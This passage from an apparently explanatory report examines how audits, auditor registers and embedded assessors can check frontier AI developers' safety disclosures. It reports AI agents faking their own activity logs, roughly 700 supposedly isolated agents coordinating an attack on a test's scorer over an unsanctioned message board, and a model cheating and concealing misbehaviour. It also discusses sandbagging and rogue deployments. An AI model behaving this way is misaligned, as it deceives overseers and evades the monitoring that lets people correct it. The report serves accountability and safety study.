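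The tip must concern a violation of federal securities law. A false statement in a safety framework is not enough by itself, and the SEC pays no award for a fine under SB 53. An employee would need evidence that the developer had also misled investors, for instance by telling them that a model had passed a safety review when managers knew it had failed. The developer does not have to be listed on a stock exchange, because the ban on securities fraud also covers sales of private shares. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who is fired after telling only a manager has no claim under it.

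## Annual compliance audits

Auditors can look systematically for misreporting that employees, journalists and harmed companies mostly find by chance, and they can look in records that the company doesn't publish. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. California and New York have no such requirement (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Nobody has carried out one of these audits yet, so the statute's wording is the best guide to what they can reveal.

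### How the Illinois audit works

The duty to hire an auditor begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't specify what period it must cover. An auditor who started in January 2028 would have little conduct to examine, because Illinois's framework duty also begins on January 1, 2028. The first report could easily appear in 2029.

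The developer chooses the auditor, and no agency has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by subcontracting the technical work to specialists.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly disqualify an auditor, but a large consulting contract might not. A developer may rehire the same auditor indefinitely, and an auditor may take a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. Since the developer pays the auditor and can replace it the following year, the auditor has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

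The developer must grant access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The auditor can then check whether passages redacted as trade secrets actually contain them. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or use of the models, so an auditor who wants either should secure it in the contract. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to show later how it reached its conclusions.

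The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so the auditor has to decide, for example, whether one skipped review among fifty is worth reporting.

The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. These are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules, such as a release checklist that two executives must sign. The auditor has to consider whether the company has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power to enforce it. A safety officer who can object to a launch but can't delay it would be a weak control, even if the company followed every written procedure.

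The auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, list its personnel and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Outsiders may find the description of methods most useful, because it should show whether the auditor examined test logs or only read policies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act grants it "with redactions". The public-records exemption covers unredacted audit reports in the state's possession, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, but the audit provision gives them no right to the redacted passages. The auditor has no duty to report anything directly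 to the state.

Under the penalty clause passed by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that has no audit faces the same fines as one that fails to report an incident. The clause sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. A bad audit result is not itself a violation, but it could lead the attorney general to find that the developer broke the framework, which carries the same fine.

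### Whether the audit covers the whole Act

Published summaries differ on the audit's scope. The Illinois Senate Democrats say auditors will assess "compliance with the law". DLA Piper (2026) describes third-party audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them safety audits.

The statute requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains more than the framework. The choice of "Section" looks deliberate, because the drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole law, including in the audit's access rule.

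| Part of the Illinois Act | Duties | Does the required audit cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 10 | Framework, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, ban on false statements, limits on redaction | Yes |
| Section 15 | Critical safety incident reports | Only through promises in the framework |
| Section 18 | Ownership statement | No |
| Section 20 | Whistleblower protections and internal reporting channel | No |

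Omitting Section 15 matters a great deal because outsiders have almost no way to discover a missing incident report. An auditor may still be able to test for one indirectly, since the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and Section 10 requires the developer to comply with its framework. If the developer commits in its framework to reporting every qualifying incident within 72 hours, the auditor has to check that it did so, but the auditor can check little if the framework says only that the company will respond appropriately.

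Section 17 gives some support to a broader reading. It lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of the Illinois Act if that law requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This suggests the drafters thought their own audit covered incident reports. However, Section 10 defines the audit, and Section 17 only determines which federal laws can replace the Act, so the narrower reading is stronger. A developer can still ask its auditor to examine Section 15 as well.

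### Auditing standards without safety criteria

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules that accountants follow when they audit financial statements. These rules require an auditor to plan the work, gather enough evidence, document it and stay independent of the client, but they don't include criteria for what makes an AI company safe.

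A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules, which specify, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. No rule specifies how hard testers must try to get dangerous biological advice out of a model before its developer may conclude that the model can't provide any.

An Illinois auditor can take its methods from accounting but will have to measure a developer mainly against Section 10 and the developer's own framework. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test every model for biological risk before release, while another promises only to "consider" outside testing. If each then releases a model after a single internal test, the auditor should report a material deviation by the first developer but could find the second fully compliant. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national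 and international standards, which may give auditors firmer criteria as those standards develop.

### Compliance, safety and assurance

Illinois requires only an opinion on compliance, which covers whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, not whether the model's risks are acceptable. A developer could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model because it set the danger threshold too high. Another might break its framework by releasing a harmless model without a required signature. A reader who takes "safety audit" literally may therefore mistake a clean report for proof that the model is safe.

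Even so, the auditor has to consider whether safety claims are true, because Section 10 bans false statements. The auditor should compare a transparency report's claims with the test results before reporting compliance.

Audit opinions also differ in how much confidence they express. Accountants give *reasonable assurance* when they have gathered enough evidence to state positively that a company complied in all material respects. This is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. For *limited assurance*, they do less work and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the company failed to comply.

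If a developer promises to review every model before release, an auditor providing limited assurance might read the policy and ask the head of safety whether staff follow it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would have to select releases, obtain the dated review for each one and compare it with the deployment log. The Act doesn't specify which level of assurance is required, but it does require the auditor to describe whether the developer complied. This suggests reasonable assurance, because the limited-assurance conclusion that "nothing came to our attention" doesn't answer that question.

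### A more ambitious proposal

In January 2026, six months before Illinois enacted its law, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more demanding kind of audit. In such an audit, outsiders with extensive but protected access to a developer's confidential information test whether what it says about safety and security is true, and also assess how well the company meets relevant standards. An auditor would check a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

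Many of the co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or certify technology, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organizations might gain work if companies adopted the proposal, so its recommendations on independence deserve close examination, although they are stricter than the Illinois rules. The table compares the proposal's eight design principles with the Illinois audit.

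| Principle | Frontier AI Auditing | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI | Catastrophic risk |
| Organizational perspective | The whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance | Compliance with Section 10 and internal controls |
| Levels of assurance | Auditor states one of four levels | Not specified |
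| Access | Model internals, training processes, records of computing use and decisions, staff interviews | "Reasonably necessary" materials |
| Continuous monitoring | Periodic audits, reviews after major changes or incidents, automated checks | Once a year |
| Independence and expertise | Disclosed financial ties, standard terms, waiting periods between industry and audit jobs | No mutual financial interest or results-based fee; access to technical experts |
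| Rigor | Auditor chooses methods and can widen the scope | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
| Clarity | Standard report; full version for the board and sometimes regulators | Required contents; redacted version for the public and the state |

The organizational perspective is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's main chatbot is well controlled but miss an internal model with fewer safeguards. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype of this kind.

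Changes after the audit can cause the same kind of error. If a developer gives a model access to a new software tool or relaxes a safety filter, a finding from the previous month may no longer apply, even though the model itself hasn't changed. An annual Illinois report could therefore be out of date within weeks of publication. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when they change.

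The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far a reader can rely on a conclusion. Each level adds to the evidence of the previous one.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several model versions, with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company; some interviews about governance | How a particular system behaves, assuming that the company's statements are true |
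| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Whether systems and wider company practices match the company's claims, with a risk of missing fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; more extensive monitoring; authority to examine any area of concern | How risky the company as a whole is, with a better chance of detecting subtle errors and deception |
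| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | How risky the company is, and that it has not materially deceived the auditor |

At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations to check whether staff ran them as described. They would also look for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. These methods directly check whether a transparency report is true. An Illinois auditor may see many of the same documents, but the Act doesn't require even the model testing included in AAL-1.

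Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Audits at the levels feasible now are therefore better at finding mistakes than lies. A company willing to hide an alarming test result from a regulator would probably hide it from an AAL-1 auditor too. But an AAL-2 auditor could make the lie riskier, because deceiving someone who samples logs and interviews several departments requires falsifying more records and involving more staff, any of whom might reveal the deception.

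### California's auditor register

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors of AI developers, but neither requires developers to have an audit. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, described the laws as a first step toward audit requirements (MLex, 2026).

AB 1405 directs California's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

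Any person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI systems or models for others may register. Applicants pay a fee and submit a business description of up to 500 words, any certifications they hold, a list of the California laws they audit under, and a written procedure that names the standards they apply. They don't have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience, so a registered firm may not be able to tell a good biological-risk test from a bad one. The register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it.

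Registered auditors must follow rules, several of which are stricter than those in Illinois. They can't audit their own work, and they must keep the documents that support their results for ten years. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bans people from negotiating for a job there while they are taking part in the audit.

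AB 1405's rules for audit reports would help anyone checking a disclosure. An auditor must identify anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. If a developer refused to provide its security logs, the auditor would have to note the gap in its report. The developer would receive that report, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

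If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general or another authority. It must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fine, but removal would stop a firm from selling covered audits in California. Licensed accountants can meet most of the rules on reports and independence by following their professional standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them.

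It is unclear whether an Illinois audit of a company in San Francisco would count as a covered AI audit. The auditor would examine many of the controls that SB 53 requires, which suggests that it would count. But AB 1405 exempts any audit required by another statute that becomes operative before the California rules take effect, and the Illinois audit starts a year before the register. The Illinois audit would therefore be exempt if "another statute" includes one from another state.

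SB 813 creates a more selective status than registration. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must develop criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider each applicant's staff, methods and independence. It must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or material misrepresentations in an audit report. Designation should therefore give a customer much better evidence of an auditor's competence than registration does.

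The law also gives developers a reason to buy an audit voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify those standards. If the groups agree on detailed standards, Illinois auditors could also use them as criteria.

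### Testing whether a developer reported every incident

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to report every critical safety incident, files 12 reports, and claims to have kept its promise. An auditor checks all 12 against the underlying records and finds them accurate. This is good evidence that the reports are true, but it is no evidence that there were only 12 incidents. The auditor examined only filed reports, so it had no chance of finding an unreported incident, however many reports the developer had filed.

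Financial auditors face the same problem with unpaid bills. To find a debt missing from the accounts, they start with supplier invoices and later payments, then check whether each one was recorded. An AI auditor would have to start with evidence of possible incidents and look for the matching reports.

Useful evidence includes:

- security alerts, especially those that staff closed as harmless;
- transcripts and monitoring records of AI agents;
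- network logs that show connections out of test environments;
- access logs for model weights;
- messages among on-call staff, complaints from other companies and anonymous employee reports.

Auditors need more than a list of confirmed incidents. OpenAI staff thought the June 27 alert was no reason to stop the test, so an auditor who searched only for events that staff had labeled serious could have missed it.

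Imagine that the developer closed 2,000 alerts during the year, and that five of them were critical safety incidents it never reported. The auditor picks 100 alerts at random and investigates each one. With *N* alerts, *K* hidden incidents and a sample of *n*, the chance that the sample contains at least one hidden incident is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Here the chance is about 23%, so the auditor would miss all five more than three times out of four.

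| Alerts investigated, out of 2,000 | 1 hidden incident | 5 hidden incidents | 20 hidden incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 300 | 15% | 56% | 96% |
| 900 | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The auditor would need to investigate about 900 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. Finding nothing in a sample of 100 would be weak reassurance, because even a company with 57 hidden incidents would pass about one time in twenty.

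Random sampling works better in financial audits than in compliance audits because a financial auditor can tolerate a few wrong invoices if they barely change the company's profit. A single unreported critical safety incident could be a serious violation, and a random sample might miss it because such incidents are rare.

Sampling from the most relevant alerts makes the auditor much more likely to find a hidden incident. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 alerts involved an AI agent using unauthorized credentials or reaching the internet from a closed test, and four of the five hidden incidents are among them. If the auditor samples 100 of those 200, the chance of including at least one hidden incident rises to 94%, with the same amount of work. The auditor has to choose the search terms, because if the company picks the 200 alerts, it can leave out those that reflect badly on it.

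These figures also assume that the auditor recognizes every incident it sees. If a misleading note from staff causes the auditor to miss half of them, the chance of finding any of the five in the random sample of 100 falls from 23% to about 12%. The deception clause makes recognition harder still, because applying it depends so much on judgment. An auditor should therefore apply its own reading of the definition to the raw records before looking at the company's classifications.

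Auditors who sample a developer's logs cannot find an incident that left no trace in them. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs. An auditor should compare the developer's logs with records that neither its staff nor its models can alter, such as a cloud provider's network and billing data, and investigate any activity that appears in only one of the two sets.

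## Assessors with access inside the companies

Illinois won't require an audit before 2028, but OpenAI has already let outside researchers work in its offices. Embedded assessors like these get access to a developer's internal systems and staff for days, weeks or months. No law requires the developer to admit them, so the two sides negotiate what the assessors may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. The assessors usually investigate a technical question, such as whether a model works against its overseers, rather than whether the company has kept every promise in its safety framework.

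### What internal access adds

Outside evaluators tested unreleased models before anyone proposed embedding them in the companies. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as hacking and deceiving overseers. But until recently, evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint (saved version) shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with only the finished model also can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

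The table matches the main kinds of internal record with hypothetical claims that each could confirm or refute.

| Record | Claim an assessor could check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from different stages of training | The model began deceiving testers only late in training | How often it deceives people in ordinary use |
| Training data and rewards | The developer did not train the model to pass this particular test | Whether the model learned the behavior in some other way |
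| Evaluation logs | The model failed 2 of 500 trials | Whether the test was hard enough |
| Monitoring records | Monitors flagged no sabotage during internal use | Whatever the monitors missed |
| Interviews | The safety team reviewed the model and could have stopped its launch | Whether the people interviewed remember correctly and speak freely |

Training data can change the meaning of a test result. If a developer reports that its model never resists being shut down, that is reassuring if the model had never encountered the test, but close to worthless if the developer trained it to pass. Only training data and evaluation logs can show which happened, says John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

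Assessors also need people who can tell them where to look. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. For example, an engineer who remembers which of 2,000 closed alerts worried the team could save an assessor weeks of sampling.

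Working from inside may distort some tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models adapt to whoever they believe is talking to them and tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An assessor who tests a model from a company's own network may therefore see slightly better behavior than a customer would. Transcripts of ordinary use avoid this problem, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling them doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

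None of this access amounts to verification if the developer chooses which records the assessors see. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published an assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol that drew partly on incidents OpenAI had shared. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught this behavior and that OpenAI had reported it, reasoning that the company would probably catch worse tendencies too. The next day, OpenAI staff looked into the ExploitGym alert and let the test continue.

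METR's reasoning was sensible, since a company that shares embarrassing incidents deserves more trust than one that shares none. But METR could not tell from the shared incidents what OpenAI's monitoring had missed or what its staff had not passed on.

### The August investigation

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate its agents, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones reported that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit.

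METR's August report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. If the three researchers had divided those items among themselves and read for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each one.

They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents instead. They acknowledged in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also conceded that the field lacks good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is trying to do.

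Some findings are therefore more reliable than others. If an AI agent points to a falsified log entry, a researcher can open the file and check. A conclusion about what hundreds of agents wanted, drawn from tens of thousands of messages, depends much more on the judgment of the AI agents that reviewed them, and six days left little time to test it.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, whereas earlier accounts said they were looking for the test's answers. The same investigation found the faked activity logs, which strengthen the case that OpenAI was required to file a report with California.

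METR's researchers focused on how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own technical report for what the company's employees knew in May and June. To check that account, an outsider would need to read the on-call staff's messages and question the people who wrote them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

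The table's terms for Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and those for Apollo come mostly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms for METR and Goodfire are OpenAI's, as quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. "Reinforcement learning" is training that rewards a model for good results, and a "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

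| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone could detect it | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analyzing model internals |
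| Size or length | Six people, four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 | Not stated |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documentation | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
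| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI authorizes; Apollo may suggest names | None listed | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
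| Publication | Two reports covering methods, conclusions and limits | Findings, after redaction | One report under Transluce's editorial control; unredacted version goes to a board committee | Findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI framed Apollo Research's task as testing four claims, including that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims in this way. The approach suits mandated disclosures well, since an assessor could take a sentence from a transparency report and look for evidence against it. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. OpenAI may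 also withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can compare this account with the developer's transparency report, which must describe how far third parties took part in the risk assessments. A developer that exaggerated their role could expect the third party to contradict it.

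The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction, because outsiders can't test those models. Transluce will be able to examine at least one of them, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings, but the public will not.

None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI complies with its own framework or has reported every incident. California's lawsuit has made incident reporting a pressing issue. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor able to compare such a list with OpenAI's confidential filings could directly test whether its reports are complete. thezvi notes that METR had asked to analyze internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example,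 but OpenAI's first phase leaves that out. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

### Talking to employees

Apollo's terms for conversations with OpenAI staff are unusually detailed. Apollo may publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

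An engineer might tell Apollo that the team skipped a safety review before it began using a model internally. Apollo can publish the claim if it finds the release records and they include no review. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. This makes some sense, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. An attestation could also help enforcement. Once OpenAI confirms a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, the statement is the company's own, and SB 53's ban on false statements probably applies to it.

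The rule is much less useful when an employee wants to report something that managers would rather hide. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach it without OpenAI's pre-approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Few people would bring a complaint about their employer to an outsider on those terms. California's whistleblower chapter doesn't help them, since outside assessors are not among the people to whom employees can safely report.

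SB 53's whistleblower protections don't extend to contractors, including outside assessors, and Transluce's published terms don't address reports to regulators. An assessor who found an unreported critical safety incident could raise it with OpenAI's executives or the board committee. California's portal accepts reports from the public, but an assessor would first need a lawyer to read the confidentiality agreement.

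Telling the developer could still have a legal effect, because the state reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knew and when. A written warning from an assessor would make it hard for the developer to argue later that it hadn't known.

### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would match the commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

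Critics don't think the November agreements fulfill that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read employees' Slack messages. Those messages could show an assessor what employees told each other about an alert before anyone wrote an official account of it. Mother Jones compared the agreements with METR's own October recommendation that outside experts should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

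Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had recently worked at OpenAI. The company had fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the August investigation, apparently, according to thezvi, for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had promised much more. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw the negotiations from the inside. Even if the firings were justified, employees who work with the new assessors may now be more careful about what they share.

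OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce wrote before the pilot began that its access would not be comparable to that. OpenAI has good reasons to keep outsiders from reading some internal messages, such as those containing legal advice or discussing personnel matters, but those reasons don't obviously apply to the channels where engineers discuss security alerts.

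Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had earlier disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, called METR's scope "extremely narrow" but thought the four collaborations reasonable if they lead to broader ones. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If he is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion on some of its four claims, particularly the one about internal use.

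### Anthropic's pledge

Amodei promised that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to remove a finding simply because it was unfavorable.

Access comparable to the risk teams' own would go well beyond what OpenAI has agreed to, since those teams can presumably read incident records and talk to anyone they need to. But TecnoAndroid observed after the November announcement that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to turn the idea into an actual program. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had previously taken part in a shorter exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments",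 in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this limitation to weaken within months.

Two of the experts Krywko interviewed thought Amodei's plan could undermine the evaluators' independence. Chiodo described auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff and then find it hard to criticize people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short visits reduce this risk but leave less time to find anything. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them, while the August investigators had at most 18 on site.

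Both experts also worried about redaction. Chiodo thought that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. That goes too far, since an unredacted report could reveal a working method for evading a monitor. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. She expects redactions to be a "political and commercial question, not a technical one", and under both companies' terms the developer first decides what counts as proprietary.

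Publication can also be delayed so that the developer can fix problems first. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they are published. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to fix flaws too, because attackers could use an unfixed flaw. However, customers may keep using a product for weeks while its developer and the assessor both know about a problem. The delay doesn't extend any statutory deadline for reporting an incident.

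### The White House Accord

OpenAI has said its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Developers agree to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work. Internal teams are supposed to address the risks that emerge, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response.

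The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. NDTV Profit reported in September that Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that never hired an evaluator would break its commitment but would not violate any statute. But if it falsely claimed that an evaluator had approved its controls against catastrophic risk, it could violate SB 53's ban on false statements.

The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigor. One might invite a skeptical team to search its incident records, while the other might hire the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow list of questions.

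Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would probably bring her firm business and might exclude small research groups that know far more about AI models. But her description of the gap doesn't depend on her commercial interest. She also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

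### Reading redactions and silence

A reader can infer a problem from a redaction only if developers are more likely to redact bad news than good. Suppose that 20 of 100 assessments find a serious problem, and that developers redact important evidence in 60% of those reports and in 30% of the rest, where the reasons are ordinary ones such as trade secrets. Then 12 of the redacted reports involve a serious problem and 24 do not. A reader who sees such a redaction should raise their estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 33%. That is a reason to ask questions, although most of the redacted reports still involve no serious problem.

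If developers redacted both kinds of report equally often, the chance would stay at 20%. The same reasoning applies to Transluce's silence about internal-only models. Its agreement bars those results whether they are reassuring or alarming, so readers can't infer anything from their absence. A blanket ban therefore protects a developer from suspicion better than case-by-case redaction does.

An assessor's comments on the redactions are more informative than the number of blacked-out lines. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. If either publishes a redacted report without such a comment, it probably judged that the missing passages didn't matter much. Silence from an assessor that had no right to comment would be very weak evidence of this.

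A refusal to attest is harder to interpret, because the employee's account may be false, or true but confidential. Readers won't know what the employee said, so they can tell only that OpenAI would not confirm something Apollo considered relevant.

Assessors sometimes decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its work on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, with the comment that it "declined to provide any formal assessment". An evaluator might decline because it had too little time or access, or because the model seemed to recognize the tests. A reader should look for the reason before concluding that the model passed or failed. The developer can't fairly cite the evaluator's involvement as an endorsement.

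A missing report is easier to notice when the assessor has announced it in advance. Apollo has promised two reports. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January 2027, and its terms let it publish without OpenAI's approval of the conclusions. If no report has appeared several months after that, journalists will know whom to ask about it.

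## Whether a checker paid by the company reports honestly

An auditor or embedded assessor who finds an unreported incident still has to put it in the report. An Illinois auditor who reports candidly could lose next year's contract, and an embedded assessor who does so could lose access to the next model.

### When honesty pays

For a checker that weighs only costs and benefits, honest reporting pays when

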